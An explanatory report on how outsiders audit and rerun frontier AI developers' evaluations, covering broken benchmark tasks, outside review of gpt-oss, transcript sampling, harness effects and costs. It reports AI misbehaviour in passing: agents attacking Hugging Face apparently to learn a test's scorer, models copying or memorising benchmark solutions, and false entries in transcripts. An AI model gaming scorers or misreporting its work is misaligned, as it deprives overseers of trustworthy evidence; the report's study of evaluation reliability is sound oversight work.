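A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests.

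OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because an older version of the benchmark contained many unfair problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what the experts had missed.

For the new audit, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail the description did not mention. One test required a new function to be called "get_annotation", so it rejected correct solutions that used any other name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

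OpenAI chose to examine problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%.

OpenAI also found signs of inflated scores. Every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the final code alone would not have shown how the model knew about a setting that the hidden tests required, but in its written reasoning, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced it.

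OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken. Teams of five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

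Broken tasks do not always lower a score. The best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, failing about 144 tasks. At least 200 tasks were broken by either count, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

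Developers also use these coding tests in safety decisions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used 477 problems from SWE-bench Verified as part of its evidence on whether the models could help AI improve itself. A reviewer of that evidence would have needed the hidden tests as well as the transcripts, because a transcript does not show why a solution failed the tests.

### Outside advice on gpt-oss

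The 2025 review of gpt-oss-120b may be the closest outsiders have come to reanalysing a developer's safety tests before a release. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, so an attacker could retrain it to remove its safeguards and improve its dangerous skills. OpenAI tried such retraining itself for biology and hacking. Its paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that the retrained models generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to fall short of its "High" danger threshold.

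According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company did not ask outsiders to repeat the work because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise that the retraining needed. OpenAI instead asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the expert Daniel Kang to review its methods and results.

The reviewers received a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the researchers. They also received transcripts, but these came from a different model, o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the method (METR, 2025). OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss, and METR then used the published paper to check what had changed. Much of the review was therefore about improving the test before it was run, rather than recalculating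 its results.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR had submitted 17, and OpenAI reported adopting 9 of them. METR counted 8 as adopted and 1 as only partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR considered it especially important because o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests. An error in ProtocolQA could therefore affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High, so METR asked for more checks. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training data with deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures, built a similar test from unpublished procedures and separated refusals from wrong answers.

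OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. It declined to use the best of several attempts in every test because it had already tried this in some places and expected little gain from extending it. It kept ProtocolQA, which a recommendation had criticised for covering real troubleshooting imperfectly, because no other test provided the same information. It also rejected a proposed comparison of refusals between open and closed models because it thought the results would reveal little.

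The most important gap was that METR could help improve the evidence but could not check whether it met OpenAI's criteria for classing a model as High. When METR asked which results would lead to that classification, OpenAI first described a "holistic process", then said it had set thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and released the model. Nobody outside the company can tell how close the review came to changing that conclusion. METR had wanted to mention differences between the draft and the final paper, but removed the reference because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. The review was also narrow, because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise.

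### What outsiders saw after the Hugging Face incident

METR had fuller access to a developer's records after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. METR was investigating an incident rather than reviewing a safety claim, but its work shows what outsiders can do with a large set of transcripts.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice. The investigators pointed out gaps in what they had seen, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them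 a more complete set of transcripts.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It withheld some figures and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

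The investigators concluded that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, and that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked. They also found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, so a reviewer cannot assume that a transcript is accurate just because software wrote it.

OpenAI helped the investigators correct at least one mistake. For much of the investigation, they thought a term that kept appearing in the records referred to a stage of a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. FDA reviewers send companies questions for similar reasons.

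The records could not resolve every question. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to look for the causes of such incidents in a model's training, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### How many transcripts to read

A reviewer who cannot read every transcript has to sample them. If a fault affects 1% of runs, a random sample of *n* transcripts has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of including it at least once. The table extends this to more common faults, with sample sizes starting at five transcripts, the minimum in the EU Code of Practice.

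| Transcripts read | Fault in 1% of runs | Fault in 5% of runs | Fault in 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 83% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Reading five transcripts would probably have been enough to reveal B4's refusals, which affected at least 30% of its runs. A sample that small would almost certainly not include a rare fault, which can still matter if the score is close to a threshold or if a single success would be alarming.

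These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. If she notices it only 80% of the time, she needs about 370 transcripts instead of 300 for a 95% chance of finding it.

She can do better by choosing transcripts according to how faults arise. Suppose one of UK AISI's 71 tasks is broken and spoils all ten of a model's attempts at it. Picking 71 of that model's 710 transcripts at random gives her about a 65% chance of including a spoiled one, while picking one from each task guarantees it.

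Programs can also search all the transcripts for warning signs, such as unusual length or a tool that the model never used. UK AISI discovered the extent of B4's refusals this way. But a program finds only the signs it was written to look for, so a reviewer still needs to read some transcripts that look normal.

### AI models as readers

AI models can read far more than people can, and reviewers already depend on them. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The software that sorted messages into categories was especially bad at telling two categories apart, so the investigators merged them.

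The audit of SWE-bench Pro gives a rough comparison between AI and human readers. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, while the AI agents and the researcher who checked their work identified 200. So the AI-assisted review missed at least 49 of the tasks the engineers considered broken, or about one in five. The types of fault it identified overlapped with the engineers' judgements in 74% of cases.

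That one in five is not a true error rate, because the engineers may have been too strict. They could also see the AI's analysis after forming their own view, which may have increased agreement. People did not check the 445 tasks that the software had not flagged, so OpenAI cannot know how many faults both groups missed.

UK AISI's experience shows how an AI reader can give false reassurance. A phrase search found that 31% of the transcripts from one model, B5, contained a warning about the developer's usage policy, and 10% contained a standard refusal. GPT-4.1 found almost no signs of refusal in the B5 transcripts it scanned. The two methods covered different samples, which may explain the gap, but GPT-4.1 also read only the model's comments. More than three quarters of B5's comments were empty, and GPT-4.1 was instructed to mark empty messages as containing no refusal.

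UK AISI checked some of GPT-4.1's labels by hand, but recommends measuring a labelling model's accuracy statistically. It also found that GPT-4.1 was more reliable when given one message at a time than when given a whole transcript. But some problems, such as a model slowly giving up, are visible only across many messages.

An imperfect AI reader can still save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, and the AI catches 90% of the faulty ones but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 59 transcripts, only nine of which are faulty. A person can read those 59 and discard the false alarms. She also has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to find out what the AI missed. If the developer also made the AI reader, she might want a second reader from another company, in case the first shares the tested model's blind spots.

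### No base rate for changed conclusions

Nobody appears to have measured how often rereading an AI developer's test records changes a safety conclusion. The known cases cannot be used to estimate a rate, because researchers mostly examined tests they already suspected or could easily obtain. For instance, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, and selected the problems its model had the most trouble solving.

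METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, but its conclusion about the risk did not. OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks but did not report that it would have made any model release decision differently.

A regulator or government institute could start measuring the rate by choosing safety claims at random from system cards and asking for the records behind each one. Before opening the transcripts, its reviewers would write down how to treat cheating, refusals and broken runs, as drug companies do in a statistical analysis plan.

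## Why rerunning a developer's AI tests gives different results

A reviewer with access to the model can rerun the developer's test instead of relying on old transcripts. Her score will rarely match the developer's exactly, but a mismatch does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The two may have used different software, budgets, scoring rules or versions of the model, or their scores may differ by chance.

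### How far chance can move a score

AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the score endless testing would give. If a model succeeds at a fraction *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves half of 200 tasks, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points.

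The rerun has a standard error too, so the standard error of the gap between two runs is √2 times as large, or 5 points. Chance produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so two runs of 200 tasks must differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Success rate on 200 tasks | Standard error of one run | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
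|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 20% or 80% | 2.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 10% or 90% | 2.1 points | 5.9 points |

Detecting smaller gaps takes far more tasks. For a model that succeeds half the time, each run would need about 770 tasks for a 5-point gap to be distinguishable from chance.

Developers often give a model several attempts at each task, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and always solves ten of the tasks and never solves the others. It has 100 successes in 200 attempts, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points if the attempts are treated as independent. But the last nine attempts at each task added no information. If the developer wants to estimate how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, the sample size is 20 and the standard error is 11 points.

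A rerun on the same 20 tasks would give exactly 50% again, because chance affected only which tasks were chosen, and both runs use the same ones. The 10-point figure can therefore overstate the effect of chance when the developer and the reviewer use the same tasks. A larger gap is hard to explain by chance, but a smaller one may also be real if the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the rest. To find out, the reviewer needs the developer's result for every attempt at every task, not just the average.

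### One model, two harnesses

Scores can differ between harnesses by much more than chance would produce. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

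| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

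News reports usually compared the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the 37.2-point difference. The formula for success rates does not strictly apply to a score based on actions, but the Provider Adapter scored more than 35 points higher at every effort level, so chance is not a serious explanation.

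An earlier experiment shows why memory matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled in the official harness. The model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also lost access to its earliest moves. When the researchers let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest that memory affects scores.

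ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's tools, so neither score is wrong. But many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which admits making this comparison, puts the Standard harness scores at 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

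In a safety test, a low score helps a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas a developer advertising a model wants a high score. If a reviewer reruns a weapons test in a basic harness and gets the same low score, she may only have confirmed that the model does badly when it cannot remember its own reasoning. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup to find out what a model can do, and a shared setup to compare models.

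The harness's effect on scores varies between models, so reviewers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can do complex work by typing commands into a computer. Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a collection of benchmark results, lists scores for the same models in several harnesses. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 51.7% and 58.4%, while Kimi-K2.5 scored between 9% and 49.4%. Two of the four were JSON and XML versions of one harness. Kimi-K2.5 scored 10.6 points lower in the XML version than in the JSON version, but GLM-4.7 scored 7.8 points higher.

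### Effort and token budgets

A model also tends to score higher when it uses more reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. But it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, higher than at low effort, so more effort does not always help.

UK AISI tested how the token budget affects models' performance on a cyber range, a simulated network that models try to break into. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. A reviewer with a tenth of the developer's budget could therefore get a much lower score from the same model and harness. If the developer's budget was also too small for the model to reach its best score, both scores would understate its ability.

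Developers can also report the score from their best setting. In its launch table for Astra, OpenAI gives each model's highest score across effort levels. Suppose five effort levels are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the five scores vary independently, the highest will be about 4 points above the true rate on average. A reviewer who reran only the winning level should expect a lower score, even if nobody made an error.

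### Scorers and task sets

Scores on AutomationBench, a test of office work in simulated business software, depend heavily on the scoring method. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 68.5% when it awards credit for each completed objective, and 41.6% when it counts only tasks that the model completed in full without breaking a rule. OpenAI reported 41.4% in its launch table, which suggests that it used the stricter method. Someone who compared 41.4% with 68.5% would find a 27-point gap caused by the scoring method rather than the model's behaviour.

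A test's makers may also change the scorer but keep the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* says that Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but uses updated programs to check the answers. A transcript that passes under one version might fail under the other. When only the scorer has changed, a reviewer can rescore the old transcripts instead of running the test again.

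When a benchmark's tasks change, scores from different versions may not be comparable. OpenAI reported 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), but 37.3% on version 4.0, which has harder tasks.

Changes to a test are easier to miss when its name stays the same. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表*, from September 2026, reproduces Anthropic's figure of 74.0%. OpenAI says in its footnotes that its own figure covers only tasks that work without the internet, and that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its system card for another model, Claude Fable 5.1. Those changes may explain the 3.8-point gap, but readers would not learn about them from the two tables alone.

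### Which model, with which safeguards

Developers sometimes test a model that outsiders cannot use. After launching Astra, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities from 5.5% to 11.5%. The Next Web reported that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell, and the company told *Fortune* it was considering restoring the lower figure. Customers who reran the test would probably get a score closer to 5.5%, but 11.5% may be a better measure of what the model can do.

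Safeguards can have an even larger effect. In OpenAI's internal test of unsafe behaviour during computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 22.0% of the time without a safeguard called AutoReview and 4.3% of the time with it. A reviewer therefore has to know whether the developer's claim is about the model alone or the model with the safeguard, which is closer to the product.

Sometimes a safeguard sends a request to a different model. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic reports in its system card that Opus 5.5 matched or beat its earlier models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cybersecurity test in the card. A reviewer who tried to check that claim with the public version could end up measuring mostly Opus 4.8.

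Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators using public access may be unable to run enough attempts for a statistically significant result, because rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send. They also point out that independent replication requires access to the same model even after the developer has replaced it.

### How reported scores compare with outside reruns

Astra's published scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 nearly agree. Anthropic's comparison table gives the model 57.9%, but OpenAI had published the same figure almost three weeks earlier, so Anthropic probably copied it instead of running the test. Artificial Analysis ran all 66 tasks three times and got 59.1%. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* later quoted Artificial Analysis's score as 59.6%. Those two scores correspond to 117 and 118 successes in 198 attempts, so a single attempt could account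 for the change.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, where the model scored 56%. All these scores are close enough for chance to explain the differences, but a test with only 66 tasks could also miss a real difference of several points.

The table below compares developers' figures with those from outside runs of three tests. The outside figure for Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

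| Test and model | Developer's figure | Outside run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | +1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | +2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | −3.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 49.0% | −3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% | 59.6% | −6.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 85.8% | −3.0 |
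| AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.6% | +0.2 |
| AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 32.1% | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 28.3% | +1.4 |

The outside score is higher in five cases and lower in four, and on average it is 1.2 points lower. This does not suggest that developers routinely exaggerate by a large amount. But nine comparisons from three tests cannot establish how often outside runs fail to reproduce reported scores, especially since one company produced eight of those runs. For AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis used a private set of 657 tasks, and the developers may have used different ones. None of the three tests measures weapons knowledge, where developers have an incentive to report low scores.

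A reviewer can't interpret the largest gap, 6.8 points for Claude Opus 5.5, from the two averages alone. Suppose Anthropic made five attempts at each task, which would fit its figure (219 successes in 330). If every attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap of more than 8.5 points 5% of the time, so a 6.8-point gap would not be unusual. But if the model had an even chance on a third of the tasks, and each of the others was one it either always solved or always failed, the same 5% threshold would be only 5.1 points. The 6.8-point gap would then need another explanation, such as a different harness or the rerouting of security tasks, which make up part of the test.

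Developers also publish scores for their competitors' models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's scores for three Claude models were 0.9 to 3.8 points lower than Anthropic's, according to R&D World. Anthropic had used a harness called mini-SWE-agent and OpenAI may have used another, so the gap is not necessarily due to bias against a competitor.

### Telling an error from a difference in method

Published figures often don't contain enough information to explain why two results differ. OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1% on AutomationBench, while Anthropic's later table gives it 28.8%. The two tables give the same scores for the three other models they both include. OpenAI may have revised the score or used a different setting, or someone may have copied a number wrongly. OpenAI also changed Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test from 4.2% to 2% and back after publication.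 Two Stanford researchers complained that the system card did not give the number of items in that test, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate's standard error.

A reviewer with more information can work through a gap in stages. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80 of 200 hazardous tasks, or 40%, and the reviewer gets 112, or 56%. The 16-point gap is larger than the 10 points that chance might explain. She first checks that both tests used the same tasks, model, safeguards and budget. She then applies her own scorer to the developer's transcripts and gets 42%, so the scorer explains 2 points. Next she reruns the test in the developer's harness and gets 43%. That 1-point difference could easily be chance, which leaves 13 points for the harness.

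The developer has made no error here, because 40% accurately describes how the model performed in that harness. The developer's conclusion may still be wrong. If it claimed that the model could not solve as many as half the tasks, it would now have to explain why a dangerous user would be limited to the weaker harness.

If the reviewer gets 55% even in the developer's harness, none of the disclosed differences explains the gap, so she compares the results task by task, looking for an error or an undisclosed setting. If most of the extra successes are on tasks that need the same tool, she reads the developer's transcripts of those tasks to see whether the tool was working. If she finds nothing, she can ask the developer to repeat the test on the original checkpoint while she watches.

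Changing one setting at a time does not always show how much each setting contributes to a gap between two scores, because one setting's effect can depend on another. On ARC-AGI-3, the Provider Adapter added 80.5 points to Astra's score at low effort but only 35.9 at maximum effort. If two settings differ, the reviewer may need to test all four combinations.

| Possible cause | How the reviewer checks it | What the developer must hand over |
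|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compare the results task by task | The result of every attempt |
| Harness | Run the test in the developer's harness | Harness code and prompts |
| Effort and budget | Repeat the test at the same settings | Every setting tried, its score and its limits |
| Scorer | Apply both scorers to both sets of transcripts | Scorer code and transcripts |
| Task set | Compare the two lists of tasks | The exact tasks, including any changes |
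| Model version | Run the same checkpoint | Continued access, with high enough rate limits |
| Safeguards | Run the test with and without them | A list of those in use and a way to switch them off |

Most of these items are files that the developer can store cheaply and send later, but providing access to the checkpoint requires the developer to keep an old model running or be able to restart it. If it can do neither, a reviewer can still rescore the transcripts but cannot find out how the model would have done in a better harness.

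## What it would cost to reproduce frontier AI evaluations

A reviewer who has the developer's files and access to the right checkpoint still has to pay for a rerun. Running the model for an automated test can cost from less than $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, which a government institute could usually afford. Experts and human test-takers cost more. If the reviewer gets the model only a week before its release, time may be a tighter limit than money.

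### A cost model

The cost of running the model is four numbers multiplied together:

tasks × attempts at each task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A full budget also covers the computers on which the model does the tasks, people who attempt the same tasks for comparison, experts who grade the answers, staff who set up the test, and secure facilities.

Suppose a developer's test has 200 tasks, the model makes ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses 5 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, each attempt costs $25, so all 2,000 attempts cost $50,000.

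| Version of the test | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 200 | 5 million | $5,000 |
| Ten attempts | 2,000 | 5 million | $50,000 |
| Forty attempts | 8,000 | 5 million | $200,000 |
| Ten attempts, tasks with twice as many steps | 2,000 | 20 million | $200,000 |
| Forty attempts, tasks with twice as many steps | 8,000 | 20 million | $800,000 |

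Doubling the number of steps can quadruple the number of tokens because many harnesses resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. The harness in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance work, does this. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth, for a total of about 5 million. After 200 steps, the total is about 20 million. A harness that condenses the history would slow this growth.

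The $5 price is also a simplification. *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the causes of events in data recorded over time, lists the prices it used. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both cost $5 per million input tokens, but $25 and $30 respectively per million output tokens. Input that the provider has stored from an earlier request costs 50 cents per million tokens.

About 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* were input. At that ratio and Claude Opus 4.6's prices, the hypothetical test would cost $56,000 without caching, or about $17,000 if 90% of the input were read from cache. If half the tokens were output, it would cost $150,000 without caching. An average of $5 per million tokens is therefore fair for a model that mostly rereads its own history, but too low for one that writes out a lot of reasoning.

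### What published tests have cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) drew on the same leaderboard and put the median cost at roughly $800 for testing one agent (a model with its harness) on eight benchmarks.

Harder tasks cost more. For *AutoformBench* (2026), it cost $125,606 to have nine models each attempt 341 tasks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

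Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an even harder test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave each model one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. If every attempt reached the spending limit, the test would cost $20,400 per model.

| Test | Attempts | Cost | Cost per attempt |
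|---|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench*, at Claude Opus 4.8 prices | 200 | $57 | $0.29 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, nine models | 21,730 | About $40,000 | $1.84 |
| The invented test | 2,000 | $50,000 | $25 |
| *AutoformBench*, nine models | 3,069 | $125,606 | $41 |
| Epoch AI's Erdős problems, one model | 68 | Up to $20,400 | Up to $300 |

Confirming that a model fails at a task can cost more than confirming that it succeeds, because a model that is stuck may keep working until it has used its whole budget. In *AutoformBench*, an unsuccessful attempt cost $57 on average and a successful one $28. More than half the money went on the 125 tasks that only one model or none could solve. The cost of failures matters for safety tests because a developer that claims its model can't do something dangerous is mostly reporting failures.

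Costs can rise quickly when a reviewer wants to know what a model could do with more effort. In the official run of the Erdős test, which Epoch AI costed at roughly $20,000, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Epoch then made more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Even the $20,000 figure understates the cost of the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software counted spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Those figures imply that the run used about $36,000 to $38,000 of computing.

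Epoch recalculated the costs afterwards and disallowed a solution that had cost $405, but it could not undo the error's effect on the model's behaviour. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have worked differently if the tool had shown the true figure. A reviewer who reruns a test with a spending limit should first convert the limit into tokens, so that a change in price doesn't change the test.

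### Which tests are cheap to repeat

Tests that ask questions with fixed answers are the easiest to shorten. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers cut the compute needed for one large collection of such tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

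Tests in which a model works through many steps are harder to shorten. The best method that Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that models solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, which shortens the tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This method is a poor fit for safety tests. It preserves the ranking of models, but a reviewer usually needs to know whether a score is above a threshold. It also drops the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability might first appear.

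*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes a different way to save money, by predicting an attempt's outcome before it finishes. This could help with ordinary coding tests. One pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one through the related SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. In a safety test, however, stopping early risks missing a late success. Astra's six attempts at one Erdős problem all succeeded, but their costs ranged from $47 to $271.

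Some tests require the model to train other models, so the reviewer has to pay for specialised chips as well as tokens. One run of MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 hours of chip time and costs about $5,500 in total. Hugging Face knows of no general way to shorten such tests.

Grading can also cost more than running the model. In PaperBench, a model tries to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch. The attempts cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's older model o1. Grading them costs $1,320 with a small, cheap model but would cost about $16,600 with o1. A reviewer who doubts a cheap model's grades may have to pay more to regrade the attempts than the developer paid for the whole run.

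These figures exclude the work of getting the test running. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, and that running the attempts one at a time could take weeks more. Their shared software reduced both to hours, partly by spreading the attempts over hundreds of rented computers. They also found a serious fault in one harness, but only after paying for the runs, when they used software to search the transcripts. Reading a few transcripts early costs little and can help avoid paying for a useless rerun.

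### People cost more than tokens

Many safety claims compare a model with people. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher who had worked on its original study of time horizons said METR had spent over $150,000 on having people do the tasks, not counting the cost of recruiting contributors and building the system. The study had 170 tasks, so the average was at least $880 per task, including those for which METR estimated the human time instead of measuring it.

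The cost rises as models improve. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR now needs much longer ones. At $125 an hour, a person's eight-hour attempt costs $1,000 and a 40-hour attempt costs $5,000.

Researchers at Redwood Research estimate that, on tasks leading models complete half the time, using a model costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost. By that ratio, a $25 model attempt corresponds to about $830 of human work.

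In the invented test, suppose three people attempt each of the 200 tasks, and each attempt takes five hours at $125 an hour. The human comparison would then cost $375,000, more than seven times as much as running the model. But a reviewer can reuse the same human scores for many models, and using them for 15 would reduce the cost to $25,000 per model.

Trials of whether a model helps people don't allow this saving, because the participants have to use the model being tested. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, involved 153 novices over eight weeks. If a reviewer repeated it and paid each person $25 an hour for 20 hours a week, wages would come to $612,000 before laboratory costs. Reanalysing the existing records would avoid these costs.

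### Days or weeks before release

A large budget is of little use if the reviewer has the model for only a few days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the access times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. Many companies disclose no access times.

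| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for access or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
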